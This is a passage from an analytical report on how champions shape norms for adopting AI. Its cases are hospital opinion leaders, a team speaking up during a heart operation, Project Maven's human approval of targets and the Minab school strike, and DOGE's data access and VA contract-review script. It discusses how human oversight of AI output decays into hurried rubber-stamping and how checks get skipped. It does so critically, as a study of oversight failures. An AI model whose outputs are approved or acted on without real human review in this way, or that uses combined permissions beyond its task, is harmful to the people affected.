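With that caution, Lomas's trial suggests that sending teams a monthly summary of how often they override an AI agent's checks may not be enough to change their behaviour. In the trial, the equivalent feedback had no effect, while a trusted doctor at the same hospital had a fair amount. Feedback has worked somewhat better in other trials, so managers have reason to try both.

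### Practices somebody else had chosen

In these trials, the leaders promoted practices that researchers had already judged to be good. The first person in a department to use an AI agent usually has no such guideline. The trials show how well a respected person passes on a rule, but they provide little evidence of whether that person would have picked a good one. A leader might well spread a careless habit just as effectively, but testing this ethically would be hard.

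Opinion leaders' influence also depended on the kind of practice. In the heart-attack trial, leaders sped up the use of aspirin and of beta-blockers, which slow the heart. They did not increase the use of clot-dissolving drugs, which are effective but riskier, among elderly patients. Many of the patients who did not get these drugs were over 85, seriously ill with something else or late in reaching hospital, so their doctors may have had good reasons. Use of lidocaine, an outdated preventive treatment, fell by about half both with and without opinion leaders. Soumerai and colleagues attributed this fall to changes in general knowledge and hospital protocols.

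One trial did involve something like a check. Coaches at three Canadian children's hospitals encouraged nurses to assess children's pain and write down the result, a small chore on every shift. Recorded assessments rose from 15% to 58%, while at three comparison hospitals they fell from 24% to 9%. The result is striking but fragile, because only 30% of eligible nurses agreed to take part and more than a third of those dropped out. Each nurse also had at least ten coaching sessions, which fits the prediction from the laboratory experiments that burdensome rules need somebody to maintain them. The trial did not show whether the habit lasted after the coaching ended.

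Most of this research does not show whether the effects last. The median trial followed people for 12 months, and some trials stopped measuring when the programme ended. For example, a trial of a programme to encourage the use of steroids before premature births collected its results during the 12 months the programme ran.

The largest gain in the review was still present a year after the programme behind it ended. In a trial at 19 hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay, the programme encouraged birth attendants to give mothers oxytocin, a drug that reduces bleeding after birth. Over 18 months, its use rose from 2.1% to 83.6% in hospitals with the programme and from 2.6% to 12.3% in the rest. But the programme combined teams of three to six leaders at each hospital with workshops, practical training, personal visits, reminders and feedback. Giving one injection per birth is also an unusually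 easy habit to adopt. Flodgren and colleagues say it is uncertain whether gains generally last, partly because staff come to look up to different people over time.

### What researchers know about champions in health care

Evidence about champions in hospitals is weaker than evidence about opinion leaders. Flodgren and colleagues excluded champions because management appoints them, so it's unclear whether coworkers follow them out of respect or because of their position.

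In *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects of innovation champions*, Shea (2021) counts both volunteers and appointees as champions, and notes that some begin as volunteers and get the title later, as NAGA's founders did.

Studies generally suggest that champions help, with several exceptions, but most record only whether a champion was present, so they can't show what the useful ones did. Reviewers have not settled what counts as a champion's activity. Shea complains that one review lists engaging in planning as an activity and engaging in team planning as a personal characteristic. Experts nonetheless rate finding and preparing champions among the more important and feasible ways to introduce a new practice. Opinion leaders are not much better understood. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, calls the usefulness of the Cochrane review "questionable"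 because it cannot identify what makes a leader effective.

Shea proposes a model for others to test. In this model, champions become more committed when they believe in the innovation and have their organisation's support, including time, training, recognition and the authority to make decisions. Commitment, experience and confidence make them better at the job, so colleagues engage with them more, and that engagement produces the impact. Shea cites a study in which appointed champions were not committed enough to inspire change, but does not think appointees necessarily lack that commitment.

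If the model is right, the most persuasive champions will often be those who believe most firmly in the tool, and they may be poor judges of when someone should check it. Oversight then depends a good deal on whether they invite colleagues to disagree.

### A new heart operation, and who could speak up

Amy Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano studied this in 16 American hospitals that adopted a new heart operation in the late 1990s. In the usual operation, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone and clamps the aorta, the body's main artery. In the new one, the surgeon works through a small cut between the ribs and blocks the aorta from inside with a balloon threaded up from the groin.

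The surgeon cannot see or feel the balloon. An anaesthetist follows it on ultrasound, while a nurse and the technician who runs the heart-lung machine watch for signs that it has moved. The surgeon therefore depends on warnings from people who were not used to challenging surgeons.

The lead surgeon was usually also the operation's main promoter. *Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) describes how four lead surgeons introduced it, using invented names for the hospitals. At Chelsea, a famous surgeon who had already done 60 of these operations did not think the technique was very challenging. He skipped the team's practice session because he thought the team needed training and he did not. At Mountain, a junior surgeon told the team that the operation would change how everyone worked and that he had to become "a partner, not a dictator". He often wore a head camera so that others could see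 what he saw and ask about it.

A nurse at Chelsea said "you are obligated to speak up, but you choose your time", while one at Mountain described an open environment with input from everybody. At a third hospital, Decorum, staff called the surgeon the captain of the ship, and a nurse who sensed a problem "might whisper to the anesthesiologist". Chelsea and Decorum eventually stopped performing the operation. Mountain became one of its most successful users, as did Janus, a teaching hospital whose senior surgeon talked his team through each step.

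The 2001 paper on all 16 hospitals drew on 165 interviews and the records of 669 operations. *Disrupted Routines*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, compares the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful. Staff felt safe speaking up in all seven of the most successful hospitals and in two of the least successful. Surgeons actively coached their teams in all seven of the most successful and in one of the least successful. In six of the seven most successful, staff remembered the surgeon saying that he needed to hear from them. Hospital size, resources, support from senior managers and a history of innovation did not explain the difference.

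This is the closest the medical research comes to a norm of oversight, because it concerns who may question work in progress. Someone who spots an AI agent's mistake is often in a similar position to the nurse. The agent may be a senior colleague's pet project, and reporting the mistake can feel like criticising that colleague. A champion who presents the agent as a finished product that changes nothing may leave colleagues thinking that checking it is not their job.

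The evidence is limited, though, because nobody assigned surgeons to hospitals at random, and surgeons who listen may differ in many other ways from those who don't. The causation could also be reversed, since people probably find it easier to speak freely when operations are going well. Edmondson and colleagues used no statistical tests because they had too few hospitals, and they call their ideas speculative. They measured success by how far a hospital took up the operation, so the study does not show that speaking up prevented errors.

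At Chelsea the team talked more than usual during the first few operations but, according to the technician, returned to their old pattern after four to six. Mountain kept the same team for its first 15 operations and did six of them in the first week, so the new way of talking had more chance to become routine.

A surgeon at another hospital, Regional Heart Center, changed course after a difficult start. At first he treated the equipment as a few new parts and worked with whoever was on duty. The first six operations were unexpectedly hard, so he brought back the people who had trained together, and the next 15 went much more smoothly. He could do this because he was still in charge and the trouble was obvious to everyone in the room. A champion whose AI agent makes a small mistake in every fiftieth invoice gets no such warning.

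## Project Maven: a Marine colonel's conditions for military AI

The surgeons at Chelsea and Mountain shaped how their teams worked for a few months. Project Maven, in the US Defense Department, lets us trace one champion's rules over nine years.

Maven began in April 2017 as a project to search drone video using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Its chief, Marine Corps colonel Drew Cukor, believed that armed forces should use AI in war only if people still made the final decision about targets and the laws of war applied to AI as they do to any other way of fighting. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, software that grew out of the project helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one missile hit a primary school.

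The case bears directly on autonomy, oversight and data access, which the hospital trials barely touched. But it is a single case with nothing to compare it to. Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Cukor every Friday for a year and whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. At first, Maven's software only labelled images, so it was not an AI agent.

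### Cukor's authority and the people he had to persuade

Cukor served as an intelligence officer in Afghanistan in the 2000s, when American forces kept much of what they knew in spreadsheets, slides and paper records. He once took a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter and found it useful mainly as a heater. Pollard's *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)* quotes an artillery officer from the book as saying, "We've killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine." Cukor concluded that poor information was getting American troops and civilians killed, and that machines could help.

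Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created the Maven team with a memo in April 2017, and the team started with $70 million. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, directed the project until the end of 2018, while Cukor ran it from day to day. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of the vision behind the project was Cukor's and predated it. Like the founders of NAGA, he argued for the idea before anyone appointed him.

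The team could buy software under flexible contracts that allowed constant updates. It still had to persuade the armed services to use the software, and it made little headway at first. Cukor also had to secure funding from Congress and recruit companies better known for online shopping and office software.

The team ran an early trial in Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because one member knew a commander. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Some models were trained on wedding photographs, and they mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The analysts soon stopped using the software.

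Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work among the analysts as free labour. This person encouraged them to try again and helped them adjust the display, for example by considering whether to mark a figure with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the figure's shoulder. Eventually the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. On another occasion, American forces were about to strike a field when the software quickly detected a farmer there. People took about 40 seconds to see the farmer, and the forces called off the strike.

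This is mostly evidence about use, and it fits the hospital trials, in which a respected colleague on site worked better than printed advice. The choice between box and blob also affected oversight, since an analyst can't check what the software has covered.

Cukor was more willing to take risks than his two conditions might suggest. He told his team not to break the law, but he minded less if they broke policy. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes how he also pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars. He argued that AI would improve only through use, and that operators would learn to trust it only by working with it.

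### The two conditions and the rules that already existed

Cullen (2026) reports in *Rules of engagement*, a review of Manson's book, that Cukor held both conditions from the start. Manson first met Cukor in 2024, so this account relies partly on the memories of Cukor and his colleagues, although the project's leaders did present Maven in its early years as a way to help people make decisions. They also said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. But according to Manson, Cukor and his backers had intended from the outset to use AI to find targets, so the condition about human decisions mattered long before the public had reason to ask about it.

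Neither condition was new. American forces already had to follow the laws of war, including the principle of distinction, which allows them to direct attacks only at military targets. The department also had a rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

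The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels" of judgement is weaker than Cukor's condition, because it could be met by a person supervising a system that chooses targets itself. Military leaders often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but Manson points out that this is not the department's policy. The directive covers weapon systems, and officers disagree about whether Maven is one. If Maven only informs people who then decide, the directive may not apply to it.

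Centuries of law supported Cukor's second condition. His first went further than the formal rule, so only the project's own software and procedures, and the people running them, could keep it in place.

### How the software handles a decision

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which puts many sources of intelligence on one digital map. Yellow outlines mark possible targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces or places the military must not strike. In the system's Target Workbench, people approve or reject targets, rank them and send them on to weapons. In the Iran war, the system also identified which unit was best placed to strike and suggested how to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

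The first condition therefore became an approval step. Manson found that the military's decision cycle involved people at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three of those points and reducing them to supervisors at a fourth. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, people still made the final decision to strike. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described choosing a target in the system as "Left click, right click, left click."

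The second condition is much harder to turn into software. A map can show protected places, but whether a building is a lawful target depends on what people are using it for that week and how many civilians an attack would probably kill. The software can only be as accurate as its records on both. Supporters told Manson that it could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and investigators can follow the trail afterwards. Some officials have also added written instructions for the language models to check whether their advice would escalate a conflict, but the models may not follow them.

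### What Cukor settled about data and suppliers

Cukor had more freedom with data. The military kept its intelligence and operations branches apart, and he spent much of his effort getting around that separation to deliver AI directly to the people running operations. The Maven Smart System does this, and by 2026 it combined more than 150 data feeds with the work of more than fifty companies. Disputes over whether officials should combine records in this way also arose in civilian agencies, under different laws.

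Cukor wanted Google to build the software. He got no reply from DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, and made no progress with Google Brain, its other research group, so he went to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google started work on the recognition software and on what Cukor hoped would be a kind of Google Earth for war. In 2018 Google employees discovered the project and protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract.

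Cukor then flew to Palantir, which he had known since about 2009. He had to persuade the company to build only a display, because it wanted to do the data analysis as well. Over six months it developed a pilot in competition with other companies. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win. Some people accused him of favouring it, which he strongly denies, and she knows of no finding against him.

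Palantir was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract. In May 2025 the department raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion. Palantir owns the underlying platform, and the government owns only what it has configured on top. Cukor favoured this arrangement, which probably makes Palantir hard to replace.

The protest at Google changed who built Maven, but the military went ahead. Something similar happened with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon began adding to Maven in late 2024. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products within six months. Palantir's chief technology officer has since said that Maven uses other companies' models.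 Google dropped its objections to weapons work in 2025. Suppliers could refuse to take part, but so far they have not been able to impose a norm on a customer that can choose other suppliers.

### What happened after he left

Manson covers Cukor's leadership most closely up to 2021. Cukor retired from the Marines and joined the bank JPMorgan Chase. In April 2022 the Pentagon announced that it would move most of Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. Frank Whitworth, who took over the agency that June, at first suspected that Maven was careless about the principles of targeting, but later came to see it as important work.

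Michael Kurilla, another senior officer, did a great deal to spread Maven. He had overseen exercises with it at the 18th Airborne Corps, an army command that became its main tester. In April 2022 he took charge of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and brought Maven into its daily work. After the Hamas attacks on Israel in October 2023, Central Command moved from exercises to combat, and in February 2024 it used Maven in more than 85 airstrikes. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 active users, and NATO had bought its own version.

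Targeting became much faster. In the first of the army's exercises, in 2020, the process took 743 minutes. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models had raised it to five thousand. A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

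The approval step survived all this, though the founders' generation had not entirely gone. People who had worked on Maven returned to the Pentagon under the second Trump administration and pushed for more AI. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to free troops from "overbearing rules of engagement". Manson also reports that at least two secret systems for the defence of Taiwan, one in the air and one in the water, could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. If the military ever used them that way, Cukor's first condition would no longer hold. Cullen writes that by the end of the book Cukor's vision seems "almost quaint".

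### Whether a human still decided

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*). Nothing public contradicts him if he meant that a person approved each strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, and planners could have prepared some of the targets before the war. If one person spent 20 minutes on each target, a thousand would take about 333 hours, which 42 people could manage in an eight-hour shift. Judging whether the reviews were careful would require knowing how many people reviewed targets, for how long, and what they could see, and the military has not published any of this. One targeting cell in the army's exercises had 20 people and was about as efficient as a cell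 of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the military staffed its wartime reviews like that, there would have been little time for each target.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks the time was far too short. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. Pollard worries that a person may formally remain in the loop but become a "validator" of work that machines have done at industrial speed, much like people who approve an agent's requests by habit.

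The campaign group Article 36 has proposed a stricter standard, which it calls meaningful human control. The standard requires that the person deciding has accurate information and a real opportunity to intervene, that the process is transparent, and that someone is accountable afterwards. A click on an approval button is weak evidence that these conditions were met.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since. But at those error rates, people who approved whatever the software suggested would get worse results than people working without it, and to avoid that they would have to catch most of its mistakes.

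### The strike on the school at Minab

The school was Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early reports put the dead at 175 or more. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a military inquiry had found the United States responsible and suggested that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. The military had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange information.

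*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, the software contained a check, and officials had the power to skip it and did. The article doesn't make clear whether the platform was Maven or another system.

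In September, news outlets reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system among the causes of the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives similar causes and adds stale satellite imagery. In March, former officers and others familiar with the campaign had already blamed people when they spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

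These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An outdated record is a human failure that could have caused the same strike without any AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with earlier American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified civilians there in 2021, which killed ten. The case for also blaming AI is that producing targets faster leaves less time to notice an outdated record, and that the system's recommendations can make an old error look freshly checked. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors.

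Nobody outside the military knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or merely displayed it, who approved the strike, how long that person looked at it, or what the review meant by reliance on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation was open. The chief executive of Anthropic, whose model was then part of Maven, said that he did not know how the military had used it, and pointed to the human who makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA criticised him for shifting the blame to an unnamed person. "A human decides" can be a rule about how to choose targets, but here it served to assign responsibility to an unidentified person.

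The strike's legality is also unsettled. According to heise online's *UN* (2026), a German news item, the United Nations considers the strike a war crime. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the American inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Cukor's second condition was that the law would govern AI like any other method of war, and without those findings outsiders can't tell whether anyone is enforcing the law.

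### How much of this was Cukor's doing

Another officer in Cukor's place would probably have accepted both conditions, since one restated the law and the other matched what the military was telling the public. His influence is easier to see where the department had a real choice. Without him, it might well have kept intelligence and operations further apart, tested software for longer before using it in war, or picked a different company from Palantir. The department's actual choices made the system faster to build and more useful to commanders, so his successors had little reason to reverse them. Checks on targets needed staff and time, and the reports on Minab suggest that the department cut the staff and that officers spent less time on the checks. This roughly fits what the replacement experiments would predict, although one case can't confirm it.

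Senior sponsors set the direction as much as Cukor did. Work, who founded Maven, told Manson that for him AI was always about pursuing autonomy, including a system that could find targets, pair them with weapons and might eventually run without people. His aim therefore went beyond Cukor's first condition from the start. Kurilla brought the system into combat, and Hegseth's department decided how much effort to put into protecting civilians.

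Cukor himself gives the sponsors most of the credit. In *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation*, an essay for Fortune, Cukor (2026) writes that Maven worked because senior leaders "owned it personally" and because the only measure that counted was what it let troops do. He urges companies to dismantle old processes and to ask "Which reviews can be eliminated?" In his view, a firm that adopts AI but keeps the same approval chains has changed nothing. Cukor now runs a company that sells AI transformation, so he has an interest in the advice.

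The essay mentions neither of the colonel's conditions. Corporate approvals differ from decisions to kill, and many corporate reviews are probably a waste of time. But the essay offers no way to tell a useless review from one that catches a rare disaster, and a measure that counts only what a tool enables would miss the difference. Feldstein similarly complains that leaders in the war confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

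Cukor sounded less certain with Manson. He told her that the technology had "dark parts" and asked whether Americans were "the best custodians of it". Lewis told O'Connor he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody will check the results afterwards, and that militaries rarely get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

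## DOGE and access to data in US federal agencies

Cukor had to win over commanders, Congress and suppliers one at a time. The staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that President Trump set up in January 2025, had the backing of a presidential order. They asked federal agencies for access to some of their most sensitive databases, and several agreed within weeks.

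This case is mainly about data access, and most of the evidence comes from lawsuits over people's access to records rather than AI agents' access. But an agent usually works through the accounts of whoever runs it, so anyone who decides what those accounts can open also decides what the agent can reach. The case also bears on oversight because of one episode in which a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a language model recommend which contracts to cancel.

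### Champions with an order from the president

Executive Order 14158, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, turned the White House's technology unit into the US DOGE Service and added a temporary organisation that would expire on 4 July 2026. Each agency head had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Elon Musk led the effort until he left the government at the end of May 2025.

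DOGE staff needed neither the managers' consent that NAGA's engineers had needed nor the respect of colleagues that the hospitals' opinion leaders, who were chosen by those colleagues, had relied on. They were unusual as appointed champions because they were newcomers who served the president's agenda and could bypass the people whose systems they were changing.

Some DOGE staff were keen early users of AI. In June 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, had used AI to help write a contract-review program for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on his second day there. DOGE officials had also proposed consolidating the VA department that handles benefit claims by relying more on AI.

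### The Privacy Act and the order against "information silos"

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The exception that mattered most here covers the agency's own employees who need a record to do their jobs. Security specialists have a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its user's task requires.

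On 20 March 2025 Trump signed another order, aimed at "information silos", databases that one part of government keeps from another. It told agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agency heads full and prompt access to unclassified data, to let agencies share and combine records, and to rescind guidance that stood in the way. It too applied only as far as the law allowed, so the Privacy Act remained in force. In practice, it probably shifted the burden of justification from the people requesting data to the officials withholding it.

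The administration had a reasonable argument for access. Many programmes pay out public money and each keeps its own records, so a payment to a dead person or a duplicate payment may only show up when somebody compares databases. Investigators cannot always know beforehand which records will matter. Government lawyers told the Supreme Court that employees charged with modernising systems and finding fraud "plainly need access to those systems", a passage quoted in the union AFSCME's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Lift Stay and Authorize Limited Discovery* (2026). They also argued that the DOGE teams were agency employees doing what other employees routinely did.

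However, if an employee's job is to find fraud anywhere, they need all the data, and the exception no longer limits anyone's access. Most of the litigation has been about whether the law permits that reading.

### Social Security records

The Social Security Administration (SSA) oversees benefits for nearly 72 million people. It holds Social Security numbers, birth dates, bank details, tax information and medical histories, and has some of this on nearly everyone in the country. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, Heytens (2026), a judge on the appeals court that later heard the case, recounts how DOGE staff arrived at the agency and sought "unprecedented" access, including to records that identified individuals. Career officials resisted and then resigned. A new acting head, Leland Dudek, granted the access.

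Two unions and an association of retired people sued the SSA on 21 February 2025. In response, senior SSA officials said under oath that the DOGE team had completed privacy and ethics training, that its purpose was to detect fraud, waste and abuse, and that the agency monitored its network continuously and kept private servers out of its systems.

Judge Ellen Hollander was not persuaded that the team needed so much data. On 20 March, the day Trump signed the order on silos, she temporarily barred it from personal data, and on 17 April she issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. OPB (2025), a public broadcaster, reported that she objected to "how they want to do the work" rather than to DOGE's aims. She accepted that rooting out fraud was in the public interest, but asked why the agency had not taken a more targeted approach. The White House told Michigan Public (2025) that voters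 had given Trump a clear mandate to uproot waste, fraud and abuse.

The government appealed, and on 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in *SSA v. AFSCME*. The majority allowed the DOGE team to have the records "in order for those members to do their work". The order contained little reasoning, and three justices disagreed with it.

### What the agency had not known

In January 2026 the Justice Department told Hollander that parts of the sworn account had been wrong or incomplete. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions, forwarded the department's notice to the appeals court. It contains these admissions about the team:

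- From 7 to 17 March 2025, members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the agency had not approved for this. The SSA could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still there.
- On 3 March a member emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Department of Labor. The SSA believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but could not open it to check.
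- One member searched personal records on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order.
- The SSA gave two members new access to personal data after the order. One never used it. The other kept it until 11 June, and the agency didn't know whether that person had looked at anything personal.
- A member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. Nobody had reviewed it under the agency's procedures for exchanging data.

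The department said that the agency had believed its earlier statements when it made them. If so, the people responsible for the checks did not know what was happening on their systems. The SSA discovered the voter agreement in November 2025, eight months after it was signed, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit.

Bisignano (2026), SSA commissioner since May 2025, told the Senate Finance Committee that searches of emails and hardware had found no evidence that the group received SSA data. He identified the signatory as a former acting chief information officer of the agency. Someone in that post would normally help enforce the rules this agreement bypassed.

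The notice also showed that six members had a shared workspace where they could combine data that each had received separately. AFSCME argues that this defeated the point of assessing each employee's need. The same problem could easily arise with an AI agent that serves a whole team. If it can use everyone's permissions at once, it may combine records that no single member was supposed to see together.

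Charles Borges, the agency's former chief data officer, had earlier alleged that DOGE copied SSA data to a cloud system without proper security or independent oversight. The agency denied it, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. John Larson, *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims* describes the January notice as partial confirmation. The notice shows that staff used an unapproved server, but not whether Borges was right about the particular copy he described.

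On 10 April 2026 the appeals court cancelled the preliminary injunction, but this was not a verdict in DOGE's favour. The majority held that the unions could sue, because exposing private records to someone with no right to see them is a harm even if that person never misuses them. Heytens compared it to a psychiatrist handing a patient's journal to the office janitor. But an injunction before trial requires a harm that a court could not repair later, and the court decided that damages or a permanent injunction might repair this one.

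The court also judged the case on the evidence Hollander had in April 2025, before the corrections. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that the judges nevertheless called the admissions "alarming". They found a second whistleblower's allegation "even more alarming". The whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE associate planned to take citizens' data to a job at a government contractor. Judge Robert King, who dissented in part, wrote that the government had given the court "patently false information".

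Hollander then allowed the unions to demand documents and testimony. The government objected in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026). It argued that the lawsuit was about granting access, not any later misuse, and that nothing remained to decide because the DOGE team had gone. Hollander (2026) rejected the motion in June.

### The "munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

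In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The VA, which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. Lavingia started work on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day. He then spent a week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

The tool was a script, not an AI agent, since it could not cancel anything or take any other action. It sent the text of each contract to a language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could do without. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

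In a follow-up, ProPublica traced many errors to how the tool worked, after obtaining the code and showing it to experts. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, which often contained little detail. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up those valuations gives about $37 billion, which might have alerted someone to the error. The correct values were already in public databases.

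The instructions caused other mistakes. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA worked or which contracts federal law required. The model therefore marked internet services as munchable. It also marked a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after failing to find any information about the contract.

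The prompts also show how DOGE staff influenced the tool's standards. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a session in which a colleague complained that the tool wasn't being "aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification responding to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark. No one seems to have corrected it for marking contracts wrongly.

Lavingia never claimed that the list was reliable. He said that he would never recommend anyone "run my code and do what it says", that VA staff corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that it would have a contingency plan before cancelling services for veterans or work it could not do itself. Its spokesman called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia argued,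 reasonably, that no one could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days.

But the deadline used to justify the tool also left less time to check it. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had been given only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their responses to 255 characters. If reviewers worked under similar limits afterwards, they would have struggled to spot a contract that the model had misread. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA might have cancelled the same contracts without the tool.

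Senators questioned the VA's use of AI after the first article. ProPublica also quoted Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who doubted that the VA had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful or duplicated others. The VA had not given Congress the details it asked for.

### The budget office's rules for AI

On 3 April 2025, about two weeks after Lavingia wrote his tool, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies should use AI. It required each agency to have a chief AI officer, a post the previous administration had created. These officers promote AI within their agencies and remove obstacles to it, but they also oversee how the agency manages the risks.

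The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. A chief AI officer can waive a practice but must justify this in writing and report it to the budget office.

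The government made one person both the appointed champion and the main internal check. This makes some sense, because someone who knows how the agency uses AI is well placed to notice a bad use, and a named official is easier to question than an anonymous reviewer. But it requires champions to block projects they are also supposed to encourage. The research on hospital champions suggests the most committed ones may find that difficult.

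It is also unclear whether the memorandum would have covered a tool like Lavingia's, because outsiders could not see how carefully VA staff checked its output. The model's output was not a principal basis for the decision if staff examined each contract afresh, but it arguably was if they mostly accepted the list, at least for contracts on which patients' safety depended. The rules also came after the tool, whereas at least one state transport department set its limits before giving staff access.

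### What remained by late 2026

In November 2025 the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said that DOGE no longer existed in centralised form. Its temporary organisation was due to expire in July 2026. DOGE staff left some agencies before others. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that the Department of Labor had no DOGE affiliates left by the autumn of 2025, while the Department of Health and Human Services described its DOGE effort as ongoing. The SSA said in April 2026 that every member of its DOGE team had left.

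The appeals court removed the injunction against DOGE's access at the SSA in April 2026, but by then there was no team to use it. A change of management had already ended the arrangement. Bisignano wrote that within weeks of taking office in May 2025 he had removed Dudek, the acting chief information officer and the temporary appointees in that office. He also created two senior posts, for risk and for security, that report directly to him. The agency has an interest in presenting these reforms as a clean break, and the lawsuit may show whether they were.

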